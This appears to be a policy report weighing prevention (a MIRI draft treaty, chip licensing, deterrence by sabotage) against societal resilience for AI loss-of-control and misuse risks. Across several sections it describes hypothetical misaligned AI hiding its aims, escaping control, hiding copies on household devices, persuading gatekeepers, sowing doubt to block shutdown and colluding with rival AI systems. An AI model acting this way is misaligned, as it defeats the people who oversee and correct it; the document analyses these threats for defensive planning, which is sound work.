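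A weak misaligned agent may be caught in time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent in a data centre that spreads malicious software through previously unknown flaws. Its operators notice and shut it down. The damage may be considerable, but nobody has to switch off anything larger than one data centre. Even a more capable system might, for a short period after escaping, still depend on computers that defenders could identify. But a superintelligence might give no sign of its aims until it no longer depended on such computers, or it might act faster than people can make decisions.

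Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, distinguish misuse from takeover by whether the harm is survivable. They think cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, wars and police states made possible by AI could be worse than any past catastrophe, but that humanity would probably survive them. A system that permanently disempowered humanity would leave nobody able to organise a recovery. The harm from weak agents would mostly be survivable, although large numbers of simple, self-copying agents spread across cloud servers and household devices could be very hard to remove.

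The condition about trust is easy to overlook because ordinary security software has no aims of its own. Against a human attacker or a weak agent, defenders can use AI systems they have tested on similar work. Against a superintelligence, they would want help from systems of comparable ability, and if alignment is hard, those systems may be misaligned too. The AI Futures Project argues that no defence exists when the attackers' and the defenders' AIs are both misaligned, though it concedes in a footnote that defence might be possible if only some of the systems were. In the worst branch of its *AI 2027* scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to defend against each other make a deal instead.

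It therefore matters whether different developers' systems share alignment failures. Developers use similar training methods, so a flaw in one company's system may well exist in its competitors' systems. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and delete a rogue system. It would probably have to be as free of constraints as its target, so defenders would be releasing one system they could not fully control to catch another.

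### Would defences designed for people stop a misaligned system?

Scher and colleagues consider defensive technology and resilience worthwhile but insufficient against superintelligence. They suggest that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favour attackers so strongly that no practical defence exists. Others may eventually favour defenders, but only after a dangerous interval, as when AI systems can attack critical software before anyone has finished hardening it. A superintelligence might also invent new classes of weapon, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

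The argument depends heavily on how many chances an attacker gets. If ten new technologies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being catastrophic and indefensible, the chance that at least one would be is 89 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be 18 per cent. Scher and colleagues do not estimate these quantities, so others can reasonably dispute their judgement of "overwhelmingly likely". Their point about a dangerous interval supports faster defence as much as prevention, since either would shorten the interval.

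Unfamiliar weapons are a greater problem for resilience. A country can stockpile vaccines for known diseases and rehearse a power cut, but it cannot rehearse an attack that nobody has thought of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls incident response and resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, and identifies preparing for unknown incidents as the challenge. General capacities such as food reserves and spare hospital beds help only if society still functions after the attack.

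Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defence against misalignment, as against misuse, lies downstream of the model. The measures that protect a bank's payment system from criminals also protect it from a misaligned agent. They also expect people to trust a system with important tasks only after it has performed well on minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran a factory. Financial controls and safety regulations would add further protection.

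The paperclip example deals with a clumsy system, but one that hid its aims would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem because developers can examine a model's internal workings and better AI helps them detect deception. Their case therefore depends on detection keeping pace with concealment, which downstream defences do nothing to ensure.

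The AI Futures Project doubts that people will be as cautious as this account requires. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their hospitals. This is good evidence that adoption can bypass institutions, but weaker evidence that people are giving up control, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still chooses the treatment.

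The group's main reply is that the value of controls depends on how capable the AI is. It agrees that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, and in its own scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity enough time to survive. It compares more capable systems to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, borrowing a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but is useless against Mossad. Organisations that expect such an adversary also check whether their own staff are secretly working for it. The equivalent for AI is to make sure that the system itself is not an adversary.

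The analogy assumes an adversary far superior to its targets. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they expect. An adviser who is unsure how capable AI will become can fund downstream defences to guard against people and near-human systems, while expecting these defences to offer very little protection against a superintelligence.

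*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes a position between these two. It argues that society may have to live with a "state of vulnerability" in which misalignment is unresolved and AI systems already operate in high-stakes settings. Rigorous testing, limits on what a system can affect, and monitoring by people and AI could, at least in theory, delay a loss of control for a long time. The companies that build and deploy AI have to provide most of these safeguards, so a government could not supply them by strengthening hospitals and power grids.

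### Preparing for a loss of control

Gruetzemacher examines what people should do once an AI system is already operating outside anyone's control. The paper uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Emergency plans are useful only when control can still be regained. For cases where it can't, Gruetzemacher recommends changing the world beforehand so that regaining control would be costly but possible.

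The right emergency plan depends on whether the AI system is resisting. Some losses of control would be accidents, for example when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. These call for circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt share trading during a crash. If a system deliberately resisted, the authorities would first isolate it, then shut down data centres and parts of the network, and as a last resort switch off power and industrial production. They would keep each measure in force until they had verified that the threat was gone, because the system might have hidden copies of itself on household devices, ready to restart when the network returned.

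The final step could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human power, and proposes ordering a shutdown only when the damage from an incident roughly matches the damage from a shutdown.

The paper recommends two kinds of resilience:

- Resilience to extreme incidents keeps containment possible however capable the system is. It relies on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from people, with the check built into their hardware. Power stations could have manual shutdown controls that nobody can override through a computer.
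- Resilience to emergency shutdowns reduces the harm that people would do to themselves by containing the system. It includes reserves of food and medicine, backup power, and plans to keep government working. Leaders who know that the population can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

Gruetzemacher argues that together these measures could also deter a misaligned system by making a takeover harder to plan and the threat of a shutdown more believable. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a system might wait until it had disabled the shutdown controls, and Gruetzemacher accepts that a system facing replacement by a newer model might take large risks.

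The proposals address two of the three conditions for resilience. Manual controls make permanent harm less likely and don't require defenders to trust an AI. The people who control access remain a weakness, because a system that can't bypass the controls may try to persuade them to let it in. A larger gap is whether defenders would have time to notice a loss of control. The paper leaves out how to detect and verify one, and says the response should still work if both go badly. But it also requires extremely confident verification before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, which is the strongest response, so a superintelligence could prevent the shutdown by creating enough doubt.

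An adviser could still begin with reserves of food and medicine, which would be useful after any long power cut. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on their findings. Hardware checks for robots need more technical work first, and many countries would have to adopt them, because a rule in one country does not stop an AI system from using robots in another.

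### Why easy alignment may still call for prevention

If alignment proves easy, misuse makes up a larger share of the remaining risk and may also grow in absolute terms. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that catastrophic misuse is very difficult with an unaligned system because nobody can rely on it to carry out a long plan, an obstacle that alignment removes.

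They conclude that this is a trade-off whose severity depends on the alignment technique, though they first present it as a dilemma in which misaligned AI threatens a takeover and aligned AI threatens misuse. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful, including to criminals. Training it to refuse harmful requests does little to offset this, since anyone who can retrain the model can easily undo it. Making a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs has no such direct link to misuse and could reduce it.

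Nielsen goes further and says that the basic danger is the power AI confers, whether people or AI systems wield it. He builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some cheap, easily made technology could end humanity or kill most people. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". One candidate is an engineered virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Another is mirror bacteria, which immune systems might not recognise because the bacteria are made from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. Nobody yet knows of a recipe that works. If one exists, a superintelligence could help people find it much sooner and with far less expertise.

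On this view, aligning one system does not help much, because other people will build or modify systems that do not refuse harmful requests. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open-weight model to be much more helpful in making pandemic agents. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want models without the usual restrictions. Nielsen adds that alignment work has made AI a more attractive product, which sped up the race to build it.

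Nielsen says the best reply to his argument is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose. They could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for DNA and use AI for defence. He expects this to work in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up with a sudden jump in capability. He is also less confident than Kapoor and Narayanan that physical obstacles would stop a biological attack, because he expects a superintelligence to operate in the physical world too. Attackers would then need less practical skill, and might get materials and equipment more easily.

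Nielsen wants more people to work on governance and defences outside the AI companies, and he wants to keep dangerous technologies from becoming easy to develop. He does not conclude that governments should impose a moratorium. Someone can therefore share MIRI's fear of catastrophe and still put much of their effort into resilience.

The table combines alignment difficulty with the offence-defence balance, again assuming that developers can build very capable systems.

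| | Defenders have the advantage | Attackers have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Resilience deserves most of the money; limits on access would cost more than they saved | Nonproliferation may be worth its costs, with outside checks on the few who keep access; resilience reduces the damage |
| Alignment is hard | Resilience copes with human attackers and weak agents; a moratorium is still needed before superintelligence | A moratorium matters most; resilience limits smaller failures and makes emergency shutdowns bearable |

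When alignment is easy and attackers have the advantage, nonproliferation can itself be dangerous because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn, a small group with sole control of an aligned and extremely powerful system could use it to dominate everyone else. In the worst version of this case, where a recipe for ruin exists and governments cannot keep AI out of the wrong hands, a moratorium might be justified even if superintelligence would be well aligned.

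A country can be in more than one column at once, because the balance between attackers and defenders differs between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders have the advantage in software, where they can use AI to search their own systems for flaws. If defenders' advantage comes from using AI, it lasts only as long as they can trust that AI, so hard alignment can also move a country from the left column to the right.

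The speed of a failure matters too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social measures have more influence on misuse than on a sudden takeover, because they assume society cannot restrain a sufficiently powerful hostile system once it is loose. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption. Resilience could make a large difference in a gradual takeover, even if alignment was hard. In that case, institutions would hand over decisions bit by bit, or a series of disruptions would weaken one system after another until they failed together.

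### How ready societies are

Evidence that resilience measures would work against AI risks is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation, and takes its examples from dangers that did not involve AI. One shows that preparations in one system can fail when another system it depends on is damaged. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because damage to roads and railways kept staff from reaching work.

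*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure a country's readiness. Its indicators cover vulnerability, or background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy dependence on digital services. They also cover coping capacity, the ability to respond just after a shock, and adaptive capacity, the ability to reduce risks over the longer term. An assessor might look at how quickly organisations install software patches, or how much medicine the country has stockpiled.

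A trial on Australia found possible improvements, including larger stockpiles and better screening of purchases that could be used for chemical or biological weapons. It could not establish whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody had defined how much resilience would be enough. The trial also covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, so a high score would be reassuring about misuse but would be little evidence that the country could detect or shut down a misaligned system.

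Companies also affect these scores. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt the framework to firms that deploy AI agents and try it on Microsoft's public documents. A company adds to vulnerability when its agents spread into critical infrastructure, and to coping capacity when it gives customers tools to spot and stop a failure. They warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword used to shift responsibility from the companies creating a risk to the people exposed to it. The adviser has reason to ask who pays for each measure, because a hospital that pays to secure an AI agent bears a cost the supplier helped create.

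Public funding was small when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February. It lists grants from the UK AI Security Institute of up to £4 million in total, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. According to Zaremba, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants in June 2026. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety includes alignment research, so the total overstates what the foundation is spending to help society absorb harm.

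Governments have a selfish reason to spend more on resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete for the net benefits of AI, meaning the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles recurring accidents well could overtake one that built the most advanced systems first, because even a modest advantage in resilience compounds over the years. The argument is persuasive for recurring failures that leave a country able to compete, but it gives no reason to expect that a resilient country would survive a hostile superintelligence.

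Several things still discourage spending on resilience. Its benefits are spread so widely that no single company or agency gains enough to pay for it, and AI developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their systems may do. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience is politically difficult in the United States because it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act on guidance, and someone can block or delay the work at many points. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and many people find it morally satisfying to put the burden on the firms that create the risk.

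Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable because it avoids a fight over slowing AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan's account suggests that a lack of opposition is not enough to get the work done. An adviser who funds hospital security should also pay for staff to coordinate the work and check that hospitals have installed the patches, and should expect less benefit if nobody has the authority to make hospitals install them.

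## Judging whether prevention could be carried out

A belief that alignment is hard supports prevention only if prevention can succeed. If nobody signs a moratorium, or one country secretly breaks it, the world still gets the dangerous system and has spent less on resilience, such as hospitals. The adviser therefore needs to estimate both the probability that alignment is hard and the chance that a given measure would stop anyone from building such a system for as long as necessary. An international agreement, national licensing and deterrence through threats of sabotage would each have to work in a different way.

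### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted the full text of a treaty. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, where each could veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Nearly all other countries would eventually have to take part, and they would join to keep their access to AI chips or under pressure from sanctions. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the United States and China alone perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

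The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could use only listed techniques and would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are deliberately low, because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

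Inspectors have to monitor chips to count operations. The usual unit of computing power is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site. Inspectors and cameras would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Connecting chips with slow cables could make training impractical while still allowing ordinary use. Chip factories would have to account for every chip they made.

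A country might still hide some chips. The table lists the draft's judgements about detection alongside the time a hidden cluster would need. The last column multiplies the draft's figures by 500 to reach the scale of Grok 4.

| Hidden cluster, in H100 equivalents | How easy to find | Time to reach the banned limit | Time to match the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 2 months |
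| 10,000 | Probably easy | 1 day | 19 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 160 years |

A cluster small enough to hide could therefore break the rules within weeks or months, but with present methods it would take many years to match the largest known training run. Better methods would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could match the Grok 4 run in about seven months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation by itself.

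For this reason the draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The ban relies on the small number of people able to do such work. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The research ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

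Under the draft treaty, governments would detect violations by combining satellite images, electricity data, chip sales records and reports from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. Governments could also demand a challenge inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence. Penalties would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres.

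The agreement has no end date, and the halt might last for decades. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit the political will does not exist.

They also warn that waiting makes the task harder. Once a model can do much of AI research, inspectors must check whether anyone is training new models and also what existing models are doing, which is much harder. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. An adviser would have to repeat that assessment for each new generation of models before trusting the rest of the plan.

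### National licensing and limits on access

A licensing law needs the agreement of only one legislature. Its regulator could monitor chips, models or both. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a national-security plan by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives. Under its scheme for licensing chips, sellers of advanced chips would apply for a licence that named the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would then compare the records with the chips on site.

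Chips could be built to shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country, or if they stopped receiving regular authorisation from their supplier. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known points. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to stop all smuggling.

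Model licences would determine who may train or release models. A regulator can audit a few large companies fairly easily, but its authority ends at the border. People in the licensing country could still download an open-weight model from abroad, and foreign developers could continue towards superintelligence. If alignment is hard, even a perfectly enforced American ban would therefore gain only about six months, which is what Scher and colleagues expect from a pause by one country. The law would have to last as long as the danger, and the regulator would have to keep lowering any limit based on computation as methods improved.

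Licensing is more likely to work against terrorists than against a superintelligence that nobody can align. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their models well enough to keep out well-funded terrorist groups, though they consider protection against the most capable states implausible. They also propose an international ban on releasing open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. A measure against misuse does some good whenever it reduces the number of dangerous people with access, but a measure against a superintelligence that nobody can align has to stop every developer. The adviser should therefore estimate a licence's chance of success separately for each purpose.

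### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will keep to a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. They propose relying instead on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals because it can dominate them if it controls the system and puts everyone at risk if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project, and a government that expects this has good reason not to start.

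This approach doesn't require governments to sign anything or to agree that alignment is hard. A leader who thinks alignment is easy would still fear a superintelligence that obeyed a rival. This gives the approach an advantage over a treaty that depends on governments sharing a fear of misalignment.

Governments would watch one another mainly through espionage. Their responses could escalate from secretly corrupting a training run to openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes and wider hostilities. Moving a data centre underground would offer limited protection, since construction would take three to five times as long and insiders could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and making sure each side knows what would provoke an attack. They intend the standoff to give countries a reason to accept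 inspections while those countries work out something more durable, and do not expect it to last for decades.

Deterrence depends on rivals noticing a project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems do AI research and compress ten years of progress into one. If an intelligence agency took six months to confirm such a project, the project would make five years' worth of progress in that time. Secret sabotage is hard to trace because training runs often go wrong unpredictably, but a government that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault has no reason to stop its project. Open attacks would send a clear message but could start a war between nuclear powers.

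MIRI's draft treaty is closer to deterrence than it first appears. Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium toothless without verification and the threat of force, and the draft includes both. The treaty's main advantage over deterrence is that governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, which makes a mistaken attack less likely, but needing that agreement is also its main disadvantage.

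### Uranium, encryption and tightening controls

Countries have kept most others from acquiring nuclear weapons, and many people look to that experience for guidance on AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear system works because its members control plutonium and enriched uranium, which nobody can build a weapon without, and that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have already taken many advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of the technology but cannot prevent it.

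Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence, the case that matters most here, could be an exception. The nuclear record is not very reassuring for that case. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. Four failures in half a century may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but a single failure could be fatal if it produced a superintelligence that nobody could align.

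In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the spread of knowledge and the falling cost of training. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. Rich companies and states can easily afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the price for everyone else. Criminals can ignore licences. As training becomes cheaper, governments must monitor smaller data centres, so the controls become more intrusive to achieve the same effect.

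MIRI's draft, for example, sets a limit of 16 chips. If methods kept improving threefold a year, that limit would have to fall below a single chip within three years to remain equally strict. Scher and colleagues agree that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong. Both sides therefore accept that a limit on computation cannot work for long by itself, but they disagree about whether governments could, or should, stop the research that makes it less effective.

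Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that answers the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises their account of AI as a normal technology and then asks what would follow if it were wrong. They read him as supporting extraordinary government action, and they give three marks by which to recognise it:

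- It restricts people because of harms that someone expects, before there is clear evidence of them.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but each one it has raises the standard of justification. MIRI's treaty clearly has the first. The second fits less well than it does for misuse, because a company that builds a misaligned superintelligence would itself be responsible for the harm. But the second mark still applies to the many researchers and chip owners who would never have built one. Whether the third applies depends on how a government acts. A legislature can debate and ratify a treaty, whereas covert sabotage of a foreign data centre would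 escape most public scrutiny.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main warning from history concerns encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The American government feared that encryption would protect criminals, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption algorithm. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions. Had the controls worked, they would have blocked a technology that now protects almost everyone and is the basis of online banking and shopping.

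An open-weight model is a file, so stopping people from copying it is much the same problem for a government as suppressing encryption software. But encryption software runs on an ordinary computer, whereas training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips. The encryption example is therefore better evidence against limits on the spread of models than against limits on training. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that societies have sometimes accepted lasting increases in government power, as when terrorism with dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI.

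They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every new release, or restrict the movement of researchers between countries. MIRI's draft partly answers this by setting numerical limits and listing the kinds of research it would restrict. But the technical body could later change those limits and definitions unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

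### Why the largest training runs are hard to hide

The best reply to the feasibility argument is that building the most advanced models still takes enormous facilities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene about 824, slightly more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI finds these sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, although it has no authority to inspect them.

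Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It also reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Training a model of fixed ability is becoming cheaper, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but frontier developers are using larger and more conspicuous sites.

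China still faces a serious shortage of AI chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei, the country's leading AI chip company, would produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of suitable memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia. However, the shortage depends partly on American policy. The Council estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

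Even a country short of chips can pose a risk. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Under the assumptions behind the table of hidden clusters, the data centre could match the Grok 4 training run in about ten weeks. Any halt would therefore need China's agreement, however far behind its chip industry is.

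The argument from visibility has a similar gap, because sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, according to Epoch AI. Going by its figures, Colossus 2 has the computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100s, so a site of just under 100 megawatts with equally efficient chips could have the equivalent of about 120,000 and match the Grok 4 training run in about seven weeks. Governments should find more sites than Epoch AI does, because they can demand sales and electricity records and recruit informants. But companies choose today's giant sites for speed and convenience, and a government willing to wait could cheat with a much smaller one.

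Supporters of prevention can also reply that a temporary delay is still useful. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can get, and conclude that nonproliferation can gain only that much time. This is a good estimate for limits on access, but not for a halt at the frontier, which also stops the leading developers from producing the advances that others copy. The relevant estimates, though rough, are those of Scher and colleagues, who expect six months of delay from an American pause, a couple of years from a pause by both powers, and possibly decades from a global one.

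The value of a delay depends on how much alignment research people do during it. In the adviser's invented forecast, halving the chance that techniques would come too late cut the probability of hard alignment from 56 to 38 per cent. A two-year pause that made this difference would have been valuable even if it then collapsed.

### Estimating the chance of success

To turn all this into a rough number, the adviser can first define success, for example as nobody training a superintelligence for ten years. The adviser can then answer the five questions that follow, assuming in each answer that the earlier steps have gone well.

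1. Will everyone whose agreement is necessary adopt the measure before somebody builds the system?
2. Does it cover the right activities, with limits low enough to stop short of danger?
3. Would someone detect a serious violation before it was too late?
4. Would governments then act, and would their action stop the project?
5. Would the measure last long enough, despite better algorithms, new chip factories and changes of government?

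Suppose the adviser's answers for MIRI's treaty are 15, 80, 70, 70 and 50 per cent. Multiplied together, they give a 3 per cent chance of success. Without the first answer, they give 20 per cent, the chance that the treaty would work if countries adopted it. A government deciding whether to give the signature that would bring the treaty into force needs the 20 per cent figure. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for the treaty needs to know how far the campaign would raise the 15 per cent chance of adoption. For deterrence, which requires no treaty, the first question is whether rival governments would believe the threat.

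Several errors lead people to overestimate the chance that prevention could be carried out. One is to treat a precedent as proof of success. Scher and colleagues say that earlier treaties show that a mechanism is possible, not that it will work for AI. Another is to count detection as prevention. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its nuclear test were public, but sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. People may also forget what happens if a halt fails. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If factories kept producing chips during a halt, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. MIRI's draft would let the executive council cap production for this reason, and an adviser should check whether any rival plan has a similar provision.

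Other errors make the result too low. A common one is to multiply separate guesses for each step without assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, governments would probably adopt a treaty this severe only if they were badly frightened, and frightened governments would also be more willing to inspect and punish. Another error is to treat today's lack of political will as permanent, when a serious accident could change it within weeks. A third is to score every measure that eventually fails as zero. If the adviser thinks alignment researchers need five more years, a treaty that collapses after six would still give them enough time.

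## Finding where prevention and resilience help or hinder each other

The adviser can now estimate how well resilience would hold and how likely prevention is to succeed. These estimates are not enough to decide how to divide a budget, because some measures are more useful once another is in place, while others undermine each other.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a danger must get through to wipe out humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Societal resilience is a broader idea that includes both response and resilience.

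Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the chance that the last layer fails once the other two have. If these chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, their product, the chance that all three layers fail, is 0.24. Halving any one of them gives 0.12. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which number they can halve most often with the money they have. Comparing percentage points would mislead funders, because a ten-point cut lowers the product more in some layers than in others. Cutting c from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it to 0.19, while cutting e from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers it only to 0.21.

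Suppose halving a layer's chance of failure costs £100 million for response, £250 million for resilience and £400 million for prevention. The first £100 million should go to response, which reduces the risk to 12 per cent. Halving response's chance of failure again will usually cost more, because the cheapest improvements have already been made. If it costs £300 million, the next £250 million should go to resilience, which reduces the risk to 6 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a large budget over all three layers. A small budget may run out before a second layer becomes better value than the first.

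The advice changes when money can hardly improve one of the layers of defence. Once a large asteroid has struck, nobody can do much to keep the damage from becoming global, so the advice is to spend on prevention, by deflecting asteroids, and on resilience, by securing food supplies. A superintelligence that nobody can align may be a worse case, since response and resilience might both be almost certain to fail. If no government could afford to halve either chance of failure, prevention should get nearly all the money meant for that danger.

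The last layer also covers only survival, so a takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would not count as a failure of it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such outcomes out of their classification.

### When one cause defeats several layers

The formula is correct only if g and e describe what happens after the earlier layers have failed. It is easier to estimate each layer separately, for instance from a drill or an audit, and then multiply the estimates, which works if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers.

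Suppose treaty inspectors, grid operators and relief agencies all rely on the same AI model, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it is misaligned and defeats all three layers. Otherwise the layers fail independently, with chances of 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75. Separate audits would still find overall failure rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, since each rate includes the 20 per cent. If the layers failed independently at those overall rates, the risk of extinction would be 24 per cent. With the shared model it is 31 per cent, of which 20 points come from the model's misalignment and 11 from unrelated failures.

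The halving rule no longer works either. Halving the ordinary failures of prevention reduces the risk only to 26 per cent, whereas halving the chance that the shared model is misaligned reduces it to 23 per cent. The risk cannot fall below 20 per cent, however much the adviser spends on reducing ordinary failures.

Software security has a formula for this problem. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers one AI system that writes a program and another that checks it. In any given situation, the first has some chance b of introducing a flaw and the second has some chance t of missing it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is:

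average b × average t + covariance of b and t

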